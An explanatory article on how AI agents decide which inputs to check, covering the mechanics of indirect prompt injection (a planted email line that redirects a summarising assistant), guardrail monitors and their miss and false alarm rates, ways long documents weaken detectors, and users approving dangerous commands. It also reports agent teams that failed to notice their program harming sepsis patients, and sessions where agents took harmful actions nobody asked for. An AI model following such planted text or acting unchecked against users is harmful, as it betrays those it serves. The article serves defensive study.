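# How AI agents choose which inputs to check when they cannot check everything

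## What an AI agent reads and what checking it costs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools and reading their output. The tools may search the web, open files, run commands, query a database or send email. People use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and handle correspondence, and this work involves reading a lot of text that neither the agent's user nor its operator wrote. Some of that text is wrong, and some may come from an attacker. Checking all of it carefully would take more computation, time and human attention than most tasks are worth, so the agent, or the people who build the system around it, must choose which inputs to check carefully. Auditors and customs officers have long faced a similar problem.

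### One task, step by step

The core of an agent is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new query includes the history, so text that enters the context (everything the model receives for a query) stays there for later decisions until the software condenses the history to make room.

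Suppose a user types, "Last night's sales report never went out. Find out why and email the team." Outside text has probably reached the model before this request does. The context includes descriptions of the available tools, some of which third parties supply through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting tools to agents. Whoever runs such a server writes part of the prompt, and Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. The context may also include stored memory. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose software passes instructive tool results to a memory component and adds what that component keeps to later calls. A false statement stored last month can therefore reappear today, perhaps with no record of where it came from.

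The agent first opens the reporting program's log and finds an error message. Error messages often quote the input that caused the failure, here a customer's name from a web form, so even a log on the company's own server can contain text written by a stranger. The agent then opens a settings file that a contractor edited in the spring, searches the web for the error, and reads a forum thread. Next, it asks a second agent, which has access to the database, whether yesterday's figures are complete. The second agent replies with a summary of what it has read. Finally, the agent writes the email and sends it. Sending is a consequential action, meaning one that is hard to undo or affects others, and by this point six or seven sources have had some influence on it.

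The user's own words make up very little of what an agent reads. In the coding sessions behind *AttnCompress* (2026), the task description accounted for 4% of the context and tool outputs for 62.6%. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) reports an average of 69% for tool outputs in another collection of coding runs, and *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports around 84% of an average turn. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that tool outputs took the largest share in real user sessions with models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how much of the tool output a stranger could have written, since it also includes text such as listings of the user's own files.

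### Planted instructions, false data and honest errors

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, to make the agent act for the attacker. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message, from a garden shop, ends with a line asking any AI assistant that summarises it to finish with a limerick about tomatoes. If the summary includes the limerick, the injection has worked, and a different last line could have led the agent to forward private mail. Nobody broke into anything, and the user did nothing unusual. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, points out that the user delivers the attacker's text to the agent.

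The gap exists because the model receives the request and the email as one sequence of tokens, the units of text that it processes. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, and both measures help. But in NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes them as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give the mechanism in symbols. Let T be the user's task, C₁, C₂ and so on the tool calls, and O₁, O₂ and so on their outputs. The model M computes its next call from all of them:

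C₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ)).

If an attacker replaces a single output, Oₜ, with an altered version, O′ₜ, the next call and every call after it depend on the alteration. The altered text doesn't have to look like an attack. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, more than crude commands.

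An attacker can also do without instructions. An invoice with a changed account number contains no command at all, only a false figure. And plenty of false figures have no attacker behind them: a server clock runs an hour slow, or a manual describes last year's version. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, keep such cases apart in the artificial agent sessions that they generated to train a monitor. Of 10,815 records, 62.9% involve indirect prompt injection, 6.5% unreliable information and 2.6% corrupted tool feedback. (The shares reflect how the researchers built and filtered their data, not how often each thing happens in the world.)

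The difference matters because a check that works on planted instructions may be useless against false data. In the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, the model specifies before each tool call which data it expects, in what format and within what limits, and afterwards extracts only the data that fit. This blocks a planted paragraph where a date is expected, but it misses a wrong date that fits the format and limits. To find that error, someone has to compare the date with a second source. It also matters whether the error is deliberate, because an adaptive attacker learns how the checks work and changes the attack to evade them, whereas checking a slow clock doesn't change its error.

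### Reading an input and checking it

When an agent reads a log, the text enters the context and changes what the model is likely to produce next. The loop doesn't require the agent to decide whether the text is true or who wrote it. The model may remark on something odd, but not reliably. A check is a separate operation that uses evidence to settle a question and has at least two possible results. The program, model or person that carries it out is the monitor, and researchers usually call a software monitor that can block things a guardrail.

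StepGuard adds a check before each tool call, run by a fairly small language model with four billion parameters. The model takes in the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history so far and the proposed call. It outputs whether the call is safe and whether the context contains a source of risk, and if so, what type. Zheng and colleagues keep these two judgments separate because an agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it has done nothing unsafe. In that case, only the check on the input should raise a flag.

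### How to measure a check

A check's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The share of flags that are correct can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how common harmful cases are.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It describes the agent and its defences together, since an attack that gets past the monitor may still fail because the model does not follow it, or makes a mistake in carrying it out.

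Many of the published figures come from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which counts over 900 combinations of task and attack, describes how a test runs. Researchers put the attack text in marked places where an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. After the run, a program inspects the state of the environment to see whether the money moved or the message went out, so no model has to judge the result. Researchers also record utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues describe their original attacks as relatively simple, so a good score on AgentDojo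 is weak evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who adapts.

### What a check costs

Zheng and colleagues had StepGuard inspect every tool call on the AgentDojo benchmark. Each inspection took 599.9 milliseconds and produced 195.5 tokens on average. The 4.22 inspections per task took 2.53 seconds in total, or 7.24% of the task time. The attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, with no loss of utility. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attack success fell less, from 21.2% to 9.3%, and utility dropped from 73.3% to 66.7%.

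A task with four calls is short by present standards. At the same pace, 300 calls would add three minutes, and the delay could be longer because the history grows. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the monitor reads the whole history every time, then after 100 steps it has read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens to check 100,000 distinct ones. Agents face the same growth, and Bolin explains that they manage it by storing and reusing earlier computation. A monitor can do the same, or it can avoid rereading altogether.

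DreamGuard does the latter. It keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the session and updates it at each step. It uses the summary and the proposed action to predict the state that would follow and score the risk, taking 25 milliseconds per call on average. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared it with six other guardrails. The table gives their results on AgentDojo, fastest first. Error rates are per agent run, not per call.

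| Guardrail | Seconds per call | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.034 | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| TRACES | 0.106 | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 0.128 | 63.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 0.446 | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 1.182 | 23.4% | 19.6% |
| GuardAgent | 7.029 | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| SafePred | 8.012 | 66.5% | 5.1% |

Taking longer did not reduce misses here, and the slowest guardrail missed two thirds of the harmful runs. The ranking is provisional because the researchers were testing their own system and retrained the trainable rivals on the data that suited their comparison. DreamGuard's false alarms deserve more attention than its speed. It flagged 3.7% of harmless runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data and thresholds, but 29.4% on AgentDojo with the same thresholds. A check's false alarm rate depends on the traffic it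 screens, so a rate measured on somebody else's traffic may be badly off.

Figures from a working service are better, though the task is easier. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Uber runs on agents for its customers. The company wanted 90% of the monitor's model calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, and in load tests the median was 19 to 25 milliseconds. The monitor answers with a single token, and about 93% of its input is the same every time, so the system can reuse most of the computation. In production it wrongly blocks under 1% of cases and wrongly allows under 2%. But it examines only users' requests and the agent's final replies, and the researchers did not evaluate it against indirect prompt injection. Web pages and logs are long and never the same twice, so the system could reuse less of the computation when checking them. The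 smallest model the researchers considered had a median delay 14 milliseconds shorter than the one they chose (81 against 95), but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99%.

The widest range of checking overhead comes from tests on a simulated robot. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached six guardrails in turn to an agent that does chores in a simulated house. The attacks came from a malicious user rather than planted content, so the miss rates don't carry over to web pages or email. AgentSpec matches proposed actions against fixed rules, which takes practically no time. It stopped 3.36% of safe instructions and missed 80.47% of attacks. RoboSafe has a language model reason about each movement, which takes 22.81 seconds per episode, and the guarded agent took 4.45 times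 as long as the unguarded one. It missed only 7.24% of attacks, but it also stopped 91% of safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks the agent finished fell from 64.77% to 11.33%. With one version of another guardrail, EMBGuard, the agent appeared slightly faster than with no guardrail, taking 0.96 times as long. An episode ends early when a guardrail blocks it, so a short running time can result from false alarms.

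Flagging an input can also deprive the agent of information it needs. If a monitor rejects a web page because of one suspicious sentence, the agent loses the rest of the page too. This is often harmless, as in Yu and colleagues' example of an agent that needs an email address and also gets back a phone number, a postal address and comments. But the comments might include news that the customer has moved, and an agent that wasn't expecting this news wouldn't notice it was missing.

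### Rare attacks and many false alarms

Suppose an agent, or a company's whole set of agents, reads 100,000 inputs, of which 10 are malicious. A check catches 90% of malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 of the malicious inputs and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are malicious, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

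p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on f than on the miss rate. Cutting the miss rate to zero would raise the number of injections caught from 9 to 10 and leave the thousand false alarms unchanged. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless input in 11,000. Injections do turn up on the open web, but the rate of 10 in 100,000 is an assumption. Any small rate would give a similar result.

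This is hard to see in benchmarks because their designers fill them with attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on 100 hand-inspected sessions, half of them unsafe. It flagged 44 of the 50 unsafe sessions and 12 of the 50 safe ones, so 79% of its flags were right. At the same two rates, the stream above would produce about 9 real finds and 24,000 false alarms. False alarms would be fewer in ordinary traffic, since half of the safe test sessions contained an attack that led to no unsafe action. But they would have to be far fewer for the flags to be worth reading.

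Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted by false alarms. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### The choices in every scheme

A checking budget is the computation, time or attention available for checks. Because it is limited, someone must decide how to allocate it and set the coverage, which is the share of inputs or actions that are checked. StepGuard checked every tool call in the AgentDojo trial, while Persona Guardrail does not check tool calls.

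When to check is a separate decision. A check can run before the model reads a tool's output, before the agent acts, or after the task is over. In household tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard, working from text alone, stopped attacks within 2% to 6% of the unguarded running time when it checked the user's request, and after 30% to 88% when it checked the agent's plan. Checking early avoids work that a later block would waste, but later checks have more information to use. This may be why RoboSafe, which checks each movement just before execution, missed the fewest attacks.

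Checks also vary in thoroughness, from comparing strings to reasoning for twenty seconds. A system can use more than one level by passing doubtful cases from a check that takes little compute to one that takes more. This is called escalation, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses it in auto mode.

Finally, the system has to respond to a flag. DreamGuard blocks an action when the immediate danger looks high and holds it when the evidence is weaker or has built up over several steps. Yu and colleagues either reject a suspicious tool output or have a model remove the offending passage. RoboGuard, another of the household guardrails, rejects the plan and requests a new one. Runs in which it stopped an attack took up to 3.81 times as long as an unguarded run. A person could review the flags instead, but at two minutes each, the 1,009 flags in the example above would take almost 34 hours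 to review, and nine of them would be attacks.

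## How attention fails in models, people and teams

Paying for 34 hours of review doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the flags. A person can approve a request without looking at it, and a language model can process a document and give a verdict unaffected by the important paragraph. The model processes every token either way, so the check takes the same amount of computation whether or not it works. Attention is therefore a separate limit from computation.

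In language models, "attention" also has a technical meaning. As a model produces each token, it computes attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the result. The weights in each attention head add up to one, so a passage in a long input shares that total with more text. How often the passage gets too little weight depends on the model, the task and the passage's position.

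### Long inputs and the middle of them

In 2023, researchers found that models answering questions from several documents used information in the middle less than information at either end, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". Models have since become much better at retrieving information. The MRCR v2 test requires a model to retrieve one of eight similar items from a very long text. In March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. By October, the top score on the leaderboard *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026) was 98.1%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

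But a retrieval test specifies what the model should look for. A monitor has to detect that something is wrong with an input without being told what or where, so a high retrieval score is weak evidence that a model can do this.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested whether models could still do an easy task surrounded by a lot of other text. They put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a context filled with other maths problems and their worked solutions, and ran 50 problems in each condition. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, went from 100% to 68%, while three other newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) changed by no more than four points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models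 lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the context length.

In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, against 22% at the end. A log with thousands of similar lines might cause the same confusion. The researchers also tried adding a second copy of the problem at the end. At 8,000 tokens this brought all nine models to within four points of their normal accuracy. The copy made the input longer and the problem no easier, so the models had not lacked the ability to solve it. (At 64,000 tokens the remedy was less complete, and two of the older models stayed 10 and 12 points short.)

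Length and difficulty usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates them by using questions about the same text that need different numbers of deductive steps. Accuracy fell when either the number of steps or the length of the text increased while the other stayed the same. The two effects were of comparable size.

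Monitors normally choose between a few verdicts instead of writing an answer, but this doesn't seem to help them with long inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Jev, a model that only selects among given options, fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. On another test, Jev did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the input. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models used as monitors also miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

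An operator can't solve this just by checking the middle more closely, because the weakest position depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. Longer inputs can also make models less reliable even on tasks as simple as repeating words, as Chroma's *Context Rot* found with 18 models current in 2025.

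### Injections in long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks for prompt injection use inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens. It tests nine detectors on research papers, résumés, code changes and email threads that run to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The table gives results for two of the four tasks, each with 100 synthetic documents.

| Detector | False alarm rate, papers | Miss rate, papers | False alarm rate, emails | Miss rate, emails |
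|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 3% | 43% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% | 77% | 14% |
| DeBERTa-based | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT-based | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Embedding-based | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 0% | 85% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 62% | 1% | 98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 0% | 95% | 0% |

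Several of these detectors gave every document the same verdict, which is no better than having no detector. PIShield is the most useful where attacks are rare, since it raised no false alarms in 100 documents and still caught two thirds of the injections in papers. But with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.7%, and at that rate false alarms could far outnumber real finds.

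Low scores on long documents might have causes other than length, so Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of harmless text around the same injection. They gave the model a paper's abstract, then the abstract with two more sections, then the whole paper. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 78% with MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, and from 13% to 45% with PromptLocate, which finds and removes suspicious passages. The experiment shows that harmless text weakens these defences, but it doesn't explain why. The injection might be too small a part of the input for the defences to detect, or the added text might have changed its position relative to the user's instruction.

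An injection's position affects the agent as well as the monitor. In code review, attacks succeeded 53% of the time when the injection was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last. Most of these tests used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but the attacks don't only work on small models. An attack that impersonates someone in authority succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6, averaged over the four tasks. With no attack, the model produced the attacker's preferred result 8% of the time.

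Warning the model not to follow instructions in the data also works less well when the input is long. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) took 694 questions, each with a short text containing the answer, and expanded the texts to about 4,000 words. With the warning, attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time on the short texts and 81.4% on the long ones.

### Splitting the input into pieces

Liu and colleagues cut long documents into pieces and ran their detectors on each piece, treating a document as malicious if a detector flagged any part of it. Smaller pieces led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, and no piece size gave any detector a good balance of the two.

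False alarms add up over the pieces of a document as they do over the steps of a long task. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, again assuming the errors are independent. A document of two pieces then has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and a document of 400 pieces has a 98% chance. For the 400-piece document to have only a 1% chance, the check could wrongly flag only about one piece in 40,000.

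*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports on a detector that slides a short window over the text and gives the document the score of its most suspicious window. On emails of 2,000 words, an injected email scored higher than a clean one in at least 99.7% of pairs, so the detector could still tell the two apart. But with the threshold fixed in advance, it flagged every clean email of that length, because the highest of several hundred scores is nearly always high. A threshold that depends on length would help, but longer emails would still produce more false alarms. To catch every injected email, the detector had to flag 0.2% of clean emails at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000.

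The pieces can also be too small. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested injection detectors on fragments of legal contracts, starting at two tokens, and reports that some detectors flagged nearly everything by 16 to 24 tokens, which is less than a sentence. The flag rate of one version of Prompt Guard instead dropped by 37.3 points when fragments grew from 64 to 96 tokens. Most of the detectors had neither problem, so an operator can avoid them by testing a detector on harmless fragments of the intended size.

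Splitting a log into more pieces requires more calls to the monitor, and each call repeats the monitor's instructions. A 100,000-token log split into 500-token pieces requires 200 calls. If the instructions are 300 tokens long, they add 60,000 tokens in total. At StepGuard's 0.6 seconds per inspection, 200 inspections take two minutes in sequence, or less in parallel.

Lost context is harder to make up for. A line about deleting old backups is normal in a maintenance manual and alarming in a restaurant review, and a monitor that sees only the line can't tell which document it came from. Overlapping the pieces prevents a cut through an injection from hiding it, but doesn't restore the rest of the document. Splitting can also remove the only evidence that data is false. If an invoice gives one account number on page 1 and another on page 9, each page looks fine by itself.

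### Removing text before the agent reads it

*PISanitizer* keeps the document whole and uses a model's attention weights to locate injected instructions. The method, from Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, starts by giving the document to a separate small model with an instruction to do whatever the text tells it to do. The model produces a single token and takes no action. For each token k in the document, the software averages the attention weights over the H heads in each layer and takes the highest layer average:

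sₖ = maxₗ (1/H) Σₕ aₖ(l, h),

where aₖ(l, h) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token k. The software then smooths these scores along the text, groups neighbouring peaks, and deletes the strongest group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections. An attacker faces a dilemma here, because an instruction that compels a model more strongly also attracts more attention and becomes easier to find.

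Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on tasks with 4,000 to 20,000 tokens of input. It reduced the success rate of a standard attack that combines several tricks from 97% to 0% on government reports, and from 66% to 1% on questions about several documents. Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds and didn't reduce the quality of answers on clean documents. These results are much better than those of the detectors on LongPIBench, but Liu and colleagues did not include PISanitizer in their comparison, and the two groups used different attacks and documents.

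The method also assumes that the document contains no instructions the model should follow. That is reasonable for a government report but doubtful for a software package's setup guide, where the instructions are what a coding agent needs. Because the method looks for commands, it isn't designed to remove a false account number.

*MINE* makes no attempt to find commands. It keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and drops the others. The selection maximises

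−½ log(1 − s²) − αV,

where s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, V is how much those passages differ from one another, and α sets the weight of the second term. Both terms are necessary. With relevance alone, attacks on a small model succeeded 12% of the time, and with α at 0.4 the rate was 0.5%. Length made little difference against ordinary attacks, but it did against an adaptive attacker who knew the method and wrote injections on the document's own topic. That attacker succeeded 4.8% of the time with short texts and 23.2% with long ones. Phan and colleagues had narrow questions to work with, such as who designed a certain building. An agent that has to find out why a report never went out can't say in advance which lines of the log are relevant.

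### People who approve commands

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the figure doesn't prove inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do read some of what they are shown, although they may reject a plan because they wanted something else rather than because it was unsafe. To tell careful approval from habit, someone has to plant a command that a careful person would refuse.

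Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier in auto mode, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

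Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, instead of 6.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. The decline could mean that approving becomes a habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

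A test environment can't show how people behave when they have something to lose. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The study doesn't show which effect was larger. The 89% also doesn't apply to subtler commands than the ones in the study. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, accepts that people tire of confirming things, but points to the remaining 11% and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison also notes that a routine-looking command can download dangerous software, and reading the command more closely would not reveal the danger.

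Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Frequent requests also lead people to turn the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. An agent that asks about everything can therefore end up with less of its work checked than one that asks about a few things.

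### Teams of agents

Several agents working together can fail to check something that one of them would have checked alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s research on why bystanders in an emergency often leave it to others to help. In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 already costs $1,445 per patient on average.

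The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, each of which wrote one part of the program. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So an operator can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable or careful the model is on its own.

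Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. On average, at least one agent noticed the harm in 27% of team runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the recommender. With Mythos Preview, no agent in any ordinary team run noticed the misinformation.

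Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. The gap shrinks to 18.4 points after controlling for whether anyone tested the program, to 16.8 after also controlling for whether anyone noticed harm, and to 3.9 after adding whether anyone tried to fix it. Together, these three factors account for 84% of the gap, but an agent can only fix what it has found, so the steps don't show how much of the gap comes from not looking and how much from not acting. On the recommender task, the same factors account for only 16% of the gap, a share that could be due to chance, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result much better than the recommender result.

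Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. The table shows how many points each of the main remedies added to the ordinary team's safety score, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | Recommender task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
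| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it, affected how much the team checked. On the sepsis task, the specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work raised the score without making agents test or notice more, probably by making each of them more cautious. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either, as one would expect if the problem is that each agent can leave the job to the others.

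These agents were all Claude models checking their own product, with no attacker involved. The same thing could plausibly happen when agents check inputs. In the sales-report example, the first agent may assume that the second has checked the database, when the second was only asked to summarise it.

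## Working out what a check is worth

In the sales-report example, the first agent could ask the second whether it really checked the database. That takes another message and some computation, and the answer may make no difference to the email. Decision theorists have had a way to price such a question since the 1960s, when Ronald Howard published a paper on "information value theory" (1966). The value of a piece of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by deciding after learning it than by deciding now:

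value = Σᵧ p(y) · maxₐ E[U(a) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a)].

Here y is a possible result of the check, p(y) is its probability, a is an available action, and U(a) is how good the outcome of that action is. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the check is worth nothing, however much it reveals. For example, an agent that will restart the reporting program whether or not a forum post is genuine has no reason to check the post.

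### The price of a single check

Suppose an agent will act on an input unless a check flags it, and will stop if the check does. Let q be the chance that the input is malicious, r the share of malicious inputs that the check catches (one minus the miss rate), L the loss that a catch avoids, f the false alarm rate, F the cost of a false alarm and c the price of the check. Then

net value = q·r·L − (1 − q)·f·F − c.

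Take an agent that pays invoices. One invoice in 1,000 is malicious, the check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a false alarm costs $2, and the check costs one cent. For a $5,000 invoice the net value is

0.001 × 0.9 × $5,000 − 0.999 × 0.01 × $2 − $0.01 ≈ $4.47.

For a $1 invoice the same check loses about 3 cents. It breaks even at about $33.

When less than about $22 is at stake, the check wouldn't be worth running even if it were free. Malicious invoices are so rare that a flagged invoice has only an 8.3% chance of being malicious. With $20 at stake, paying a flagged invoice loses $1.65 on average and stopping it loses $1.83, so the agent should pay whether or not the check flags the invoice.

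Checking is also not worthwhile above a certain invoice size, because the agent can refuse to pay. If refusing a harmless invoice costs the same $2 as a false alarm, then above about $2,000 refusing every invoice is better than paying them unchecked. The check on the $5,000 invoice is worth $4.47 compared with paying unchecked, but only $1.47 compared with refusing. For very large invoices, refusing is better than checking because the 10% of attacks that the check misses cost too much.

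| Amount at stake | Best policy with these numbers |
|---|---|
| Under $22 | Pay, even if a check would flag it |
| $22 to $33 | Pay, because the check costs more than it gains |
| $33 to about $19,700 | Check, and pay if there is no flag |
| Over about $19,700 | Don't pay on the strength of this check |

The same arithmetic shows how thorough a check should be. A check that caught 99% of malicious invoices but cost 50 cents would be worth $4.43 on the $5,000 invoice, slightly less than the one-cent check. Running the one-cent check a second time would add about 42 cents if the two runs' errors were independent, and nothing if both runs missed the same invoices. Anthropic's testers were close to the second case, because they caught very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

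F is easy to underestimate, because a false alarm can waste time and also lead the agent to change a correct answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares ways for a model to verify its own answers. On school maths problems, verifying a selected 3% of answers gave accuracy 1.06 points higher than verifying all of them, and used 91.2% fewer tokens on verification. On commonsense questions, verifying everything turned 5.94% of answers from right to wrong. On a harder maths test, allowing the model a longer first answer did about as well as selective verification and used less compute. The compute set aside for checking may therefore be best used on the original work.

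The price c also varies widely between checks of similar quality. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that look for false citations, found that verification by language models costs about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools. Letting the models use tools raised the cost another two to five times without a proportional gain. Because false citations are usually rare, the models were worth using only in special cases, such as a queue of already suspicious papers or a process in which a person later removes the false alarms. Some studies leave out part of c. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which has coding agents verify selected steps, counts its small local verifier as free.

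### Attention priced by the amount of information

The formula treats a check as something that either happens or doesn't. Attention also comes in degrees, and economists have a theory of how a sensible decision-maker would divide it. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. In the version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, the decision-maker chooses how the action y should depend on the state of the world x, so as to maximise

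E[U(y, x)] − λ·I(y; x).

The second term is the penalty for using attention. I(y; x) is the mutual information between action and state, which measures how much learning the action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the state, on average. It is zero if the person takes the same action in every state. λ is the penalty per unit of information.

A rationally inattentive person never spends attention distinguishing two signals that lead to the same action, which is Howard's principle again. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) shows that this also holds when several players choose what to learn. A rationally inattentive person still makes random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake or when attention takes less effort.

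The theory also gives an exact condition for ignoring something completely. Maćkowiak and colleagues state it for any set of actions. For an agent that can go ahead or stop, with the same q, L and F as before, it becomes

q·e^(L/λ) + (1 − q)·e^(−F/λ) ≤ 1.

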